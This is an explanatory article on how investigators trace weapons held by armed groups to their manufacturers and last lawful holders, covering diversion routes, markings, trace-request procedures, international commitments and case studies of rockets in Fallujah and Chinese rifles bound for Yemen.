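# How weapons and AI held by armed groups are traced to their suppliers

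## What does it mean to say who supplied an armed group?

Arms tracing reconstructs a weapon's path from the factory to whoever ends up holding it. Police forces developed it to solve gun crimes. Its systematic use in wars began at the end of the 1990s, when the United Nations Security Council started appointing panels of experts to monitor arms embargoes. According to Gramizzi's *Weapons Tracing in Conflict Theatres* (2014), researchers, non-governmental organisations and journalists then used it in conflicts that no embargo covered.

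Many of the weapons discussed here belong to non-state armed groups, meaning insurgents, militias and terrorist organisations that fight outside any state's regular forces. When a newspaper reports that a country "armed" such a group, it may mean that a factory in that country made the rifles, that the country's army once owned them, or that its government gave them to the group. Only the last of these is an accusation, and the marks on a rifle usually show only which factory made it.

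### From the factory to the group

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a factory in country A, the manufacturer, makes a rifle and stamps it with a factory mark and a serial number. Country B's defence ministry buys it, making B the first buyer, and signs an end-user certificate, in which the importing government declares that the weapons are for its own use and often promises not to pass them on. B's arsenal adds an import mark, records the rifle and issues it to a garrison. B is now also the last lawful holder, meaning the last state, company or person on record as holding the rifle legally. Some years later, a rebel group has it. The passage of a weapon from lawful custody to an unauthorised user is called diversion, and whoever passed the rifle to the group, knowingly or not, is its supplier.

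Who supplied the rifle depends on how it finally reached the rebels, which the factory stamp does not show. If B's government sent it to them, B is the supplier. If a quartermaster sold it to them, he is the supplier and B is only the last lawful holder. If B gave it to an allied government, C, which then gave it to the rebels, C is the supplier, but records will still list B as the last lawful holder unless somebody recorded the transfer to C. If the rebels captured the rifle when they overran the garrison, nobody supplied it in any useful sense.

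Gramizzi divides a trace into five stages: identify the weapon, confirm its identity with the maker or the maker's government, find the first legal recipient, follow the custody after that, and establish how the weapon reached the parties to the conflict. The early stages succeed far more often than the last. *Typology of Diversion* (2018) reports 11,093 cases of diversion recorded by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a London-based organisation that inspects weapons in war zones. In almost all of them, CAR could name both where the item was made and where its own staff saw it, but it could identify the point of diversion in only 1,072, just under a tenth. Traces failed because records had been lost or were never complete, some items lacked conclusive marks, and some governments and companies did not answer CAR's requests.

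A trace can identify a weapon's manufacturer and last lawful holder without showing whether that holder passed it on deliberately. In 2013, the UN experts on Côte d'Ivoire, which was then under embargo, found two lots of launchers for non-lethal rounds in the national stockpile, with 270 launchers in each. A Brazilian company, Condor Non-Lethal Technologies, had made them and sold them to the presidential security services of neighbouring Burkina Faso under a contract of August 2012. Although the recipient in Côte d'Ivoire was a government and not an armed group, the case involves the same roles, with a manufacturer in Brazil and a last lawful holder in Burkina Faso. Gramizzi leaves open whether the Burkinabè government took part in the transfer on purpose.

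### How else could the group have got it?

Any account of a recovered weapon competes with others. A rival explanation is another way in which the group could have got the same item, and an investigator has to consider at least these six:

- Deliberate supply by a state, out of its own factories or arsenals. Conflict Armament Research attributed 236 of the 1,072 cases to state backing of some kind, but in only 44 did the items go directly from the country of manufacture to the unauthorised user. All 44 lead back to a single country, which the digest does not name.
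- Retransfer by an ally, which buys weapons ostensibly for itself and passes them on. This pattern accounts for the other 192 state-backed cases. Mike Lewis, then CAR's head of enhanced investigations, described one version to British members of parliament in the Committees on Arms Export Controls' *Oral evidence* (2021): weapons left eastern Europe under one country's end-user certificates, on aircraft whose flight plans named a different country, generally a neighbour of Syria.
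- Capture from government forces. Islamic State acquired very large quantities of Iraqi army equipment in this way.
- Corrupt sale by soldiers, police or officials. The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, examined more than 3,000 rounds of ammunition from Turkana in northern Kenya and neighbouring parts of Uganda and South Sudan. It linked the cartridges circulating among pastoralist communities there to stocks that the three governments had issued to their own police.
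- Purchase on the black market. In 2011 and 2012 the Survey's local collectors tracked the illicit prices of 19 models of weapon in Lebanon. Prices climbed as the killing in neighbouring Syria escalated, with a correlation of 0.81 for weapons and 0.93 for ammunition, according to the review *Gun violence* (2021).
- Local manufacture, which leaves no earlier lawful holder to find. The man who attacked the synagogue in Halle in 2019 carried a home-made sub-machine gun, and a defective one.

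Armed groups also get weapons by stealing from badly guarded stores and by looting after a state collapses, as in Libya. A single weapon can pass through several of these routes. For example, rebels can capture a rifle and sell it to a dealer, who sells it to a second group in another country. It is true that the second group bought the rifle on the black market, but that describes only the last sale. A claim about supply therefore needs to specify which transfer it means.

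Capture accounted for 30 per cent of the cases in which CAR could identify the point of diversion, state-sponsored diversion for 22 per cent, leakage from poorly secured stockpiles for 12 per cent and state collapse for 5 per cent. In another 27 per cent, a national authority had lost the items by means CAR could not determine, and the cause of the remaining 4 per cent was unclear. These shares are a limited measure of how common each route is, because they count cases, and a case can be one rifle or a shipment. Measured by rounds of ammunition, state-sponsored diversion is larger than capture, with 119,406 of the 206,198 rounds compared with 3,600. CAR also warns that the figures do not represent the risk in any country or region, because it gathers more data where security and local authorities permit.

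Still, they fit a wider change in researchers' thinking. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers concentrated on brokers and international trafficking. Fieldwork among armed groups, much of it in Central and West Africa, then showed how much these groups relied on nearby sources, above all captured weapons and leaks from state stockpiles. How a group gets its weapons affects what outsiders can do about it. Several EU states suspended export licences to Uganda after CAR presented evidence that weapons sold there were moving on to South Sudan with the complicity of at least parts of the Ugandan government and army. But Lewis told the Committees on Arms Export Controls that there is not a great deal anyone can do about battlefield capture.

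### Documenting a weapon in the field

An investigator needs to see the weapon to choose between such explanations. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sends small teams to work alongside local security forces and peacekeepers and inspect what those forces have seized, what fighters have surrendered or hidden, and sometimes what insurgents still hold. According to CAR's *Field Work*, the teams photograph every item and record the date and coordinates of the site. In sensitive places, local collectors trained by CAR do part of the work.

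Researchers also use the many pictures that fighters post themselves, and Lewis called much of that work very good. But he objected that a rebel video shows the impressive weapons and leaves out "the 100 boring Kalashnikovs", which may reveal more about regular supply. Researchers who handle a weapon can also see alterations and traces of removed marks, and can prove, sometimes to a court's satisfaction, that it was in a given place on a given day.

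Conflict investigators seldom get a second chance to examine a weapon. Police can re-examine a gun they have seized, but a conflict investigator may need several permissions for a single visit, and the owners may have moved the weapons before the next one. A misread digit therefore usually goes uncorrected. Gramizzi cites figures from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, showing that 70 per cent of the tracing requests made up to 2011 failed because the information in them was incomplete or wrong.

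The papers and packaging around a weapon can matter as much as the weapon. Two cartridges from the same production lot usually carry identical marks, and the full code tends to appear only on the box, so an investigator who photographs the cartridges but not the crate loses the more useful evidence. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) also collects packing lists, cargo manifests and bills of lading, the receipts that a carrier issues for goods. It interviews the people who used the weapons, including rebels, and does no undercover work. Interviews can provide information that physical evidence can't, such as whether a crate came by truck at night or from an abandoned barracks, though a fighter may have reasons to protect a patron. After the visit, CAR's analysts check the record for inconsistencies and, for some items, send a trace request, a formal question to a government or manufacturer about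 where the item went.

### Who investigates, who pays and who grants access

UN expert panels have the most official standing but little power. The Security Council appoints them, and member states pay for them through the UN budget, yet they cannot compel anyone to open an armoury. Because the experts are not UN staff, they also have to negotiate their own arrangements with bodies such as INTERPOL.

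CAR, founded in 2011, has no official powers either, but the European Union has funded iTrace, its database of diverted weapons, since 2013. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/612* (2026), the EU pays €6 million of the current phase's €8.4 million budget, and CAR and the German Federal Foreign Office pay the rest. The money comes with conditions. CAR works on the project under the responsibility of the EU's foreign policy chief. The project plan, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of a global reporting mechanism* (2026), gives priority to countries of particular concern to member states, among them Iraq, Libya, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen. CAR must get a Council working party's approval before it starts substantive work in a country new to the project. CAR's managing director, Marcus Wilson, called the EU's support "useful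 both financially and politically" in Positive News' *The deadly weapon detectives*.

The sponsor influences where the teams go, but it has not kept European weapons out of the findings. In the 2018 data, states that had joined the Arms Trade Treaty made the items in a third of the cases, and all 16 of those states were European.

The other investigators work differently. The Small Arms Survey does commissioned work, such as a 2002 study of post-war Kosovo for the UN Development Programme, so it tends to have data on places where a client wanted it. Armament Research Services, a technical consultancy, publishes identification guides and reports on particular finds, including Spanish rocket launchers held by Yemen's Houthi rebels. Governments also investigate. The United States, for example, checks on equipment it has donated to forces in Iraq and Afghanistan.

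Access probably distorts the evidence more than money does. Researchers mostly see weapons that a state's forces or a rival group took from the group under study, and *Gun violence* warns that whoever holds the weapons may manipulate the selection. For example, a government that blames a neighbour for a rebellion would rather display foreign rifles than the ones its own officers sold. States that export weapons also refuse to cooperate. When CAR, with British funding until July 2020 and German funding afterwards, checked on weapons delivered to Somali forces, the outright refusals came mainly from the exporting states.

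### Weighing a mark

Suppose the team has its photographs and the rifle carries A's factory mark. Does that point to A's government? The likelihood ratio gives a way to answer. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if explanation 1 is true) ÷ P(evidence, if explanation 2 is true)

Explanation 1 is that A's government sent the rifle to the rebels. Explanation 2 is that the rebels captured it from B's army, which buys its rifles from A. If 90% of rifles would carry a legible factory mark in either case (all the percentages here are invented), the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the mark favours neither explanation, even if the photograph of it is sharp.

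If B's import mark would appear on 60 in 100 captured rifles and 3 in 100 rifles sent straight from A, finding it favours capture by a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = 20. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the odds at 20 to 1. But the mark doesn't help distinguish capture from the possibility that B's own government gave the rifle away, because it would appear on 60 in 100 rifles either way, making the ratio 1.

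Conflict Armament Research (CAR) recorded 291 cases of loss "by undetermined means", which illustrate this difficulty. Import or arsenal marks identified the last lawful holder in 178 cases, and end-user certificates did so in the other 113, but neither showed how the holder lost the weapons. For the 113, CAR judged capture or poor storage more plausible than an unauthorised retransfer because the weapons had turned up inside the country that signed for them, a fact that marks on the weapons could not show.

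The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Conflict Armament Research's *Faster, Higher, Further* describes how armed groups already use commercial markets to get drones, and a group may also obtain an AI model without dealing with its maker. The company that trained the model is its manufacturer, and identifying that company does not show who, if anyone, supplied the model to the group.

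## How is a marked weapon traced to its last lawful holder?

Investigators trace a marked weapon by asking its maker, then each recorded owner, who had it next. The last lawful holder they reach may have lost it decades before an armed group got it. The method works only if somebody marked the weapon when it was made and imported, and kept proper records, according to *Marking and Tracing* (2021), a briefing by IANSA, an international network of groups that campaign against gun violence.

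### Marks on weapons, rockets and crates

*The International Tracing Instrument* (2018), prepared by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) with CAR, reports that national laws often require a factory to mark a weapon's critical parts with the manufacturer's name, the country and year of manufacture, the calibre and a serial number. Many military weapons have a number or symbol that identifies the factory instead of a name, with a model designation beside it. Two factories can stamp the same serial number on their rifles, so a trace requires the manufacturer and model as well as the serial number.

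Some serial numbers include a date. Kurdish forces took a Romanian machine gun numbered F-5253-2012 from Islamic State in northern Iraq in August 2014, and Romania's records show that it was exported on 6 December 2012. A Belgian FAL rifle found in Kobane, in northern Syria, had only a running number, 1557540, which still dated it to 1980 or shortly afterwards. Both cases come from Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), a study of more than 40,000 items that opposing forces recovered from the group.

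Factories make rockets and cartridges in batches, and every item in a batch shares a lot number. In Romanian lot 12-14-451, the middle figures match the year of production, 2014. A Bulgarian anti-tank missile came from lot 1-15-((11)), where 15 stands for 2015 and ((11)) is the factory's code. The missile also had its own serial number, 286.

A lot number leads to a single sale if one buyer received the entire lot, but the lot can still end up in several armouries. Bosnia and Herzegovina told CAR that a factory there had made more than 200,000 M79 anti-tank rockets between 1980 and 1992 and delivered all of them to the Yugoslav military. When Yugoslavia broke up, its successor states inherited rockets with the same lot numbers. Slovenia recognised eight of the lots that CAR had found in Iraq and Syria, but said it had sent its rockets to a Slovak company for destruction in 2005. Slovakia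 confirmed that the company had disposed of them. If both governments are right, the rockets CAR found came from another country's share of those lots.

Buyers may add their own marks. An import mark identifies the country that brought the weapon in, and sometimes the year, so an investigator can start with that country and skip the earlier owners. Arsenal marks similarly show whose stockpile a weapon entered. CAR found Iraqi arsenal marks on 127 of the weapons it examined in Iraq, a tenth of the total, which showed that they had entered Iraqi stockpiles before the 2003 war. Marks on a crate can even identify the contract under which its contents were sold. Boxes of Belgian heavy machine-gun ammunition from an Islamic State convoy had marks linking them to a 1980 contract with Libya, so CAR knew the buyer before it wrote to anyone.

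A serial number identifies a weapon only to someone who has a record of that number. A second FAL rifle from Kobane had a legible number, 1527473. Belgium confirmed that the rifle belonged to an order of 24 October 1979, which the manufacturer had shipped to Pakistan. Pakistan's government confirmed that the rifle had arrived but could not say where it went next. The Belgian administration's export records for 1975 to 1979 had been accidentally destroyed, although those for the years before and after survive. Pakistan is therefore the last lawful holder on record, and about 35 years of the rifle's history are missing.

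### A trace request, step by step

A trace request starts with identifying the weapon, and experts at a 2018 UNIDIR meeting in Geneva called mistakes at this stage a critical obstacle. INTERPOL already offers a firearms reference table and a database of illicit arms, and the experts wanted national authorities to use both more.

When a state disputes an identification, it isn't always clear who is wrong. By November 2017, Romania had confirmed 12 of Conflict Armament Research's (CAR) identifications of Romanian weapons and rejected 11, saying either that the items were not Romanian or that Romanian manufacturers could not identify the numbers. Independent experts whom CAR consulted agreed with CAR's identifications.

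A project plan published by the Council of the European Union describes the rest of CAR's procedure. The field team selects items for tracing in the iTrace database, and a tracing unit reviews the other evidence from the site and adds requests where needed. The system numbers each item and combines items from one country into a single message. For military goods, CAR sends the message to that country's mission to the United Nations in New York. For goods outside export controls, such as mobile phones, it writes directly to the manufacturer or exporter. The request contains the marks, the photographs and the circumstances of the find, according to a briefing by CAR's Damien Spleeters reported in the trade newsletter WTTL.

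The recipient then has 28 days to answer, and CAR may not publish anything about the item in that time. If no answer comes, CAR may send a reminder, which does not extend the period. If the recipient answers, CAR asks for any clarification it needs and writes a summary, known as the right of reply, for the recipient to check. The recipient has 28 days to do so, and another 28 for each reissued version. The exchange ends when the recipient accepts the text, lets the time run out, or asks for changes that CAR considers invalid or superfluous. In the last case, CAR must mention the objection in the text. CAR repeats the agreed wording exactly wherever it publishes the case.

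If the reply names the next holder, CAR sends that party a new request and the procedure starts again. If three successive holders each used both 28-day periods in full, the requests would take 168 days in total, even with everyone cooperating.

A published trace can also contain less than CAR knows. Spleeters said some manufacturers will name their distributors only if CAR doesn't publish the names, and CAR agrees to this. In the Islamic State study, CAR withheld most of what governments had told it about brokers, shippers and quantities.

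### What states have promised each other

Governments and companies answer CAR's requests at their own discretion. The International Tracing Instrument (ITI), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 8 December 2005, sets common rules for tracing requests between governments. On the last day of negotiations, delegates had still not agreed whether it would be legally binding or a political commitment (Small Arms Survey, 2006). They chose a political commitment, so a state that ignores it does not violate a treaty.

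The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* applies to small arms, such as rifles and pistols, and to light weapons, such as heavy machine guns and portable rocket launchers. It does not cover ammunition, so a state that follows it fully may have good records of a launcher but no records of the rockets it fires.

States agree to mark weapons at manufacture. The marks should be easy to read, durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable after removal. Governments must also be able to trace weapons and answer requests, while respecting any restrictions on the use of information they receive. Scoop's *Illicit Weapons Report Gives Guidelines On Tracing* describes a draft that already contained these terms. Each state also names a national point of contact for these matters and reports on its work every two years.

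UNIDIR lists import among the points at which states have committed to marking weapons, but the negotiators failed to make import marking mandatory. The Small Arms Survey called this "a crucial weakness", because many traces start from an import mark. Without one, the investigator has to start with the manufacturer and rely on every later owner having kept its records.

The ITI sets a minimum of 30 years for keeping manufacturing records and 20 years for all other weapons records. The Arms Trade Treaty, a binding agreement on the international trade in conventional arms, requires only 10. A state could therefore destroy a 15-year-old export record without violating the treaty, but it would be breaking its commitment under the ITI.

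States have been slow to carry all this out. UNIDIR compiled the actions that states agreed to at five UN review meetings between 2008 and 2016. At all five, states called for help with marking and record-keeping, and at four they agreed to set up and use points of contact, a measure already in the 2005 ITI.

### How often governments answer

Between 2015 and 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests, nearly two-thirds of them to governments, and received 1,238 replies (40 per cent). CAR's *A Case For Tracing* sorts the replies into three classes. An "expansive" reply gives all the information CAR asked for, or more. A "permissive" reply gives CAR a basis for investigating further, and a "dissuasive" reply gives it no basis for doing so. Most replies were permissive, and about a quarter of those led to a request to someone further along the supply chain.

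The 40 per cent figure counts all replies, including dissuasive ones, so it does not measure how many cases were solved. A good reply can cover much more than the item in question. When CAR asked Romania about a single propelling charge recovered in western Iraq in July 2017, the reply documented a consignment of 11,634 rockets. Across the five years, respondents supplied documents on the transfer of another 162 million items.

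In 30 per cent of the attempted traces, CAR could not get the records. Somebody had destroyed or discarded them, they had reportedly "expired", or the state or company that held them no longer existed. Missing records are likely because many of the weapons are old. Of the 2,578 recovered weapons for which CAR had established a date of manufacture, 71 per cent were older than the ITI's 20-year period for keeping export records, and 64 per cent were older than its 30-year period for manufacturing records.

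A government could therefore have destroyed the export records for most of these weapons and still have complied with the ITI. But the periods are minimums, so weapons among the 71 per cent may still be traceable. Belgium, for example, confirmed its 1979 order when CAR asked decades later. The EU's project plan reminds member states that they can still share older records that exist, and CAR recommends keeping digital records indefinitely.

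CAR's archive grew from over 600,000 items to more than a million by March 2026, but its latest published response rates appear to be those for 2015 to 2019.

The replies are also unevenly spread. Seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of CAR's requests. This probably affects which countries appear in its findings, because CAR can document a case when an exporter discloses its sales but is left with a gap when the exporter doesn't reply. A count of the countries named in such reports therefore partly reflects which ones replied. The project plan acknowledges the problem and commits CAR to saying openly when a state has answered transparently and, where the answer supports it, that the original transfer was legal. When a state has not replied, CAR must write that it "cannot pronounce on the legality of the transfer".

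### Romanian rockets in Fallujah

In June 2016, Iraqi special forces recovered several 73 mm PG-9 anti-armour rockets from Islamic State in Fallujah. Some came from lot 12-14-451, made by the Romanian company UM Mija. CAR's report gives a fairly complete history of that lot.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2014 | The US Department of the Army signs an end-user certificate with a clause against re-export |
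| 23 October 2014 | Romania licenses the export |
| 4 December 2014 | The US Army receives 9,252 rockets |
| 27 January 2015 | The US Army confirms the delivery in a certificate |
| 26 June 2016 | Iraqi forces recover the rockets in Fallujah |
| 30 June 2016 | CAR documents them in Baghdad |
| July 2016 | Islamic State publishes a video showing a crate from the lot |
| 26 January 2017 | CAR sends Romania a trace request |
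| 23 February 2017 | Romania replies, with copies of both certificates |
| September 2017 | CAR finds rockets from the lot in Tal Afar and western Mosul |

Based on Romania's reply, the US Army was the last lawful holder. The United States had promised in the certificate not to pass the rockets on without Romania's consent. According to CAR, the United States did not notify the supplier states before retransferring such weapons, and those states told CAR that they considered these retransfers to be diversion.

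No document in the trace records the handover to Syrian fighters, so CAR had to infer it. The crate in the video was among equipment that Islamic State said it had captured from the New Syrian Army near Al Bukamal, on the Iraqi border. The United States had armed and trained this opposition group. It also gave Soviet-type weapons to the Iraqi army, so the main rival explanation is that the army received the rockets from the United States and Islamic State captured them in Iraq. CAR rejected this partly because it had not seen similar material in Iraqi stocks. A crate in the hands of a US-backed Syrian group is also much easier to explain if the United States sent the rockets to Syria.

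The crate appears only in a propaganda video, and the New Syrian Army disputes the capture. Its spokesman, Mzahem al-Saloum, said that the fighters had not taken the rockets to Al Bukamal and that some were meant for a second wave of the attack, which never happened (The Defense Post, *Did ISIS kill Iraqis with weapons the US gave to Syrian fighters?*). If he is right, Islamic State did not get the rockets in that battle. But his denial also implies that the New Syrian Army had rockets of this type, which supports CAR's claim about where the United States had sent them.

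The battle at Al Bukamal probably came too late to explain the rockets that Iraqi forces found in Fallujah on 26 June. The Defense Post reports that coalition aircraft left the battle to attack a large Islamic State convoy near Fallujah, and CAR dates the recovery of weapons from a convoy there to 29 June. If the battle did come too late, Islamic State must have had another source for the same lot, perhaps an earlier loss by the same group or a different one.

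A Bulgarian manufacturer exported a missile with serial number 286 to the US Army on 12 December 2015 through an Indiana company, Kiesler Police Supply. Iraqi police recovered it from Islamic State in Ramadi 59 days later, on 9 February 2016. The short interval makes a long series of owners unlikely. In December 2016, the Syrian opposition group Jaysh al-Nasr published a photograph of its fighters with missile 365 from the same lot, which suggests that both missiles had gone to Syria through the same supply chain.

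It is less certain how Islamic State got these weapons from the opposition. CAR's background information pointed to several routes, including capture in battle and the merging of opposition groups. CAR could not rule out direct supply to Islamic State from Jordanian or Turkish territory, where groups with shifting allegiances collected their weapons.

The trace does not show that American officials wanted Islamic State to have the rockets. The United States was at war with the group and had equipped the New Syrian Army to fight it. The United States very probably supplied the Syrian opposition, but it did not supply Islamic State if that group captured the rockets. The broken clause is evidence that the United States passed the weapons on without permission, but it does not show who made that decision or how seriously they considered the risk of losing the weapons.

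The exporters' knowledge is also uncertain. Spleeters said the supplier governments had believed the United States was the real end user, as the certificates stated. Mariya Petkova, a Bulgarian journalist who had investigated the sales, thought her government probably knew the weapons were going to Syria, because the American and Saudi armies do not use Soviet-style arms. A signed certificate is consistent with both accounts, because an exporter would ask for one whether it believed the buyer or only wanted to be able to say later that it had.

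Whether a retransfer breaks a promise to the exporting country depends on the paperwork. CAR traced 72 other PG-9 rockets from Fallujah to an April 2003 shipment from Romania to an American company, United International Supplies. That sale used an international import certificate, which has no re-export clause, so the decision to re-export lay with the American authorities. Although these rockets reached the same armed group as the others, re-exporting them broke no promise to Romania.

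The United States could have cleared up much of this by saying where it sent the rockets, but it did not answer CAR's trace requests. Spleeters said that US internal policy is not to respond to them. The documented custody of lot 12-14-451 therefore ends with the delivery certificate of 27 January 2015, and the rockets' later movements can only be inferred from where they were found.

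## What can serial numbers and rare models show when no government answers?

When governments do not answer trace requests, investigators can still compare recovered weapons with one another. A factory normally numbers its rifles in the order it makes them and packs them in roughly that order. If an army buys a consignment, stores the crates together and later sends some of them on, the rifles in those crates will still have serial numbers close to each other. A dealer who buys rifles one or two at a time from deserters, thieves and other dealers ends up with numbers from across the factory's output.

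Investigators look for a serial cluster, a set of recovered items whose serial numbers are closer together than expected by chance. A cluster is evidence that the items stayed together for most of the way from the factory, but it does not identify who kept them together.

### Chinese rifles on the way to Yemen

*An Iranian Fingerprint?* (Bahadur, 2021) applied this method to the Type 56-1, a Chinese copy of the Kalashnikov with a stock that folds underneath. Jay Bahadur, a former coordinator of the UN's expert panel on Somalia, wrote the study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, an international network of experts. Foreign navies had repeatedly found these rifles on dhows, the region's small trading and fishing boats. The boats were apparently supplying the Houthis, the movement that seized Yemen's capital in September 2014 and has since fought a Saudi-led coalition.

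Bahadur collected the serial numbers of 5,169 rifles, all made by one Chinese plant, Factory 26, between 2015 and 2018. They came from six sources:

| Source | Date | Rifles |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure by the USS Monterey, northern Arabian Sea | May 2021 | 2,555 |
| Seizure by the USS Jason Dunham, Gulf of Aden | August 2018 | 2,515 |
| Saudi seizures of two dhows, Gulf of Aden | April and June 2020 | 55 |
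| Dealers, soldiers, guards and civilians in Somalia | December 2020 to July 2021 | 38 |
| Seizure by anti-Houthi forces, Aden | December 2018 | 5 |
| A Yemeni arms dealer's storehouse, Sana'a | July 2020 | 1 |

The serial numbers run from 60000111 to 63048118. Bahadur sorted them and calculated the gap between each number and the next. The numbers were one apart in 289 cases (5.6 per cent), within 100 of each other in 90.5 per cent, and within 500 in 98.5 per cent. He concluded that a state arsenal was the only plausible source of so many recently made rifles with such close numbers. A statistician familiar with illicit arms research reviewed the data and agreed, based on the same assumptions.

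Neither China nor Iran answered Bahadur's trace requests, so his conclusions depend on assumptions based on how other arms-producing countries work. He assumed that the factory numbers its rifles in an unbroken sequence, that China exported them legally, and that each export consignment normally contains a single run of numbers. He also assumed that the buyer's storekeepers keep the runs more or less together, and that the buyer does not divide a consignment among several regions or countries. He treated the cargoes that navies caught as typical of the ones that got through.

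### How close would the numbers be by chance?

Bahadur does not calculate what chance alone would produce, but his published figures are enough to do so. The range covers 3,048,007 numbers. If 5,169 rifles were scattered at random across it, the average gap would be 3,048,007 ÷ 5,168, or about 590. In a random scatter, the share of gaps no longer than some distance d is then:

share of gaps up to d = 1 − e^(−d ÷ 590)

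For a distance of 100 this gives 16 per cent, far below the 90.5 per cent that Bahadur found. (His study also gives 63098435 as the highest number on the Jason Dunham's rifles, which is above the stated maximum for the whole set. One of the two must be an error, but using the higher one only raises the average gap to about 600.)

This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the factory probably never used most of those three million numbers. The 2018 rifles start at 63000005, and rifles with 2020 markings that Bahadur found in Somalia have numbers beginning with 650. On the Monterey's rifles, the numbers climb to 61132171 and then jump to 62000076 within the next two rifles. The most likely explanation is that the factory starts a new series every year and leaves the rest of the old one unused. The jump, which Bahadur took as a sign of two separate stockpiles, would also appear in a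 single stockpile holding two years' production.

The serial numbers that Bahadur published reach at least 60231326, 61132171, 62135532 and 63048118 in the four series. If the factory stopped at exactly those points, it used only about 547,000 numbers, and the average gap expected between randomly scattered serial numbers shrinks to about 106. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from Bahadur's figures and do not appear in his study.

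| Distance to the next number | Observed | By chance, all numbers used | By chance, only 547,000 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Up to 10 | 43.2% | 1.7% | 9% |
| Up to 100 | 90.5% | 16% | 61% |
| Up to 500 | 98.5% | 57% | 99% |

The right comparison probably lies between the two columns, since the factory may have made rifles with higher numbers that nobody recovered. In the last column, the 98.5 per cent within 500 is not evidence of clustering. The short gaps still are, because more than four in ten rifles lie within ten numbers of the next, nearly five times what chance would produce even in the column less favourable to Bahadur.

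Both columns also assume that dealers buy a random sample of the factory's whole output, which they don't. If one army in the region had lost a large consignment, local dealers would mostly be selling rifles from it, and the serial numbers would be fairly close together. For example, ten of the rifles that Bahadur's researchers found in Somalia, in seven different towns, have numbers within 6,144 of each other. Black-market rifles can therefore form clusters when most of them come from one source, but these clusters are much looser than those on the dhows. Leaving out extreme outliers, Bahadur found that the rifles were on average 15 numbers apart on the Jason Dunham's dhow and 83 on the Monterey's. Part of the difference arises only because the navies counted more rifles.

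### From a common store to a country

The two American seizures account for 98.1 per cent of the serial numbers. Because each boat's cargo was loaded as a whole, the 5,070 rifles on board are closer to two pieces of evidence than to 5,070. Each cargo supports the conclusion that most of it came from a single store or a few stores.

The serial numbers do not even connect the two boats with each other, since the Monterey's rifles end at 62135532 and the Jason Dunham's begin at 63000005. But the Monterey's cargo is linked to the Saudi seizures of the year before, because a rifle from those seizures, number 62114524, falls between two of the Monterey's, 62114422 and 62114575.

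Bahadur's argument about the rifles seized by the Jason Dunham relies on dates as well as serial numbers. Nearly all the rifles had 2018 markings, and the ship seized them on 28 August of that year. He thinks this left too little time for a third party to buy them from China and deliver them to Iran, and calls a direct sale "almost certain". The short interval does make a long chain of owners unlikely. But China could have sold the rifles to another government that shipped them itself in the same time, so the dates don't prove that Iran was the first buyer. A direct sale to Iran would have been legal, because the UN embargo in force at the time did not cover small arms.

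At least one other government had rifles from the same factory series. Bahadur's researchers found a Type 56-1 in Baidoa, in southern Somalia, with the serial number 60061006, which is within the range he studied. Its markings showed that it had belonged to the Somali army, and according to documents it came from a consignment that Djibouti delivered in June 2017. A serial number in that range is therefore not enough to connect a rifle with Iran.

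Bahadur left that rifle out of the 38 that he linked to Iranian shipments. His researchers had found 49 Type 56-1s among 417 weapons in Somalia, and he set 11 aside after checking production dates and other markings. Nine of those were made in 2020, and he excluded them partly because no such serial number had turned up in cargoes seized on the way to Yemen. The decision is sensible, but it weakens the evidence from the remaining rifles. He kept them partly because they resembled the seized ones, so the resemblance is not independent evidence of a common source.

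The closest match is rifle 63017103, which a civilian had near Tukaraq, on the front line between Puntland and Somaliland. Its serial number is three away from that of a rifle the Jason Dunham seized. The match shows that the Tukaraq rifle came from the same stretch of production as the seized rifles, but the exact distance adds almost no further evidence. The seized rifles averaged 15 numbers apart, so roughly a third of all the rifles in that stretch would be within three numbers of a seized one by chance.

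A stamp on the same rifle, "21 SEP", is better evidence of who had held it. Someone added the stamp after manufacture, and the Houthis took Sana'a on 21 September 2014, so Bahadur infers that the rifle reached the Houthis before somebody sold it on to Somalia. For most of the other rifles, he could not tell whether traffickers had unloaded them on the way to Yemen or brought them back from there.

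The case that Iran was the supplier depends on what else was on the boats. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2022) inspected the cargo seized by the Monterey in August 2021. The 52 heavy AM-50 rifles and 194 rocket launchers had the markings and technical characteristics of Iranian products. So did 164 of the machine guns, which an American inventory obtained by Bahadur had listed as Chinese or probably Chinese. The missiles came in the same kind of plastic tube as missiles from earlier seizures, and the green plastic around some of the weapons had also been seen before. According to the panel's evidence, the dhow's master had also been on one of two dhows that the USS Winston Churchill stopped off Somalia in February 2021. That dhow's hold was empty, but the other carried rifles in similar green wrapping, and the warship had seen the two trying to transfer cargo the day before.

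A navigation device, reportedly from the dhow seized by the Monterey, had stored a position near the Iranian port of Jask for 4 May 2021, two days before the seizure. According to a UN member state, the crew of the boat that carried the rifles in February said they had been told to collect their cargo at Jask. The panel could not verify either point and warned that coordinates on a device do not prove the boat was ever there.

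Nobody can check the serial numbers of the February rifles, because the US Navy reportedly threw the cargo overboard before anyone recorded them. A later bulletin by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime nevertheless describes the numbers as almost consecutive, but its source, Bahadur's study, gives only a rough inventory of that cargo.

The telescopic sights are much better evidence than the wrapping because a government answered a question about them. Belarus told the panel that it had exported the sights to Iran between June 2016 and April 2018. Iran had signed an end-user certificate stating that only its defence ministry would use them. This ordinary kind of trace, which failed for the rifles, identifies Iran's defence ministry as the last lawful holder of the sights. The seizure was the fifth since 2018 to include sights exported from Belarus to Iran.

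Iran told the panel that it had not sold, exported or transferred the weapons to Yemen, and that "mere appearance or similarity in markings" should not lead to conclusions about origin. That is a fair objection to identifying weapons by their looks, since a copied design can mislead, but it does not address the Belarusian export records. Iran replied separately that its military units were still using the sights and had not passed them on. Either Belarus identified the wrong sights, Iran did not know what had left its own stores, or Iran's reply was untrue.

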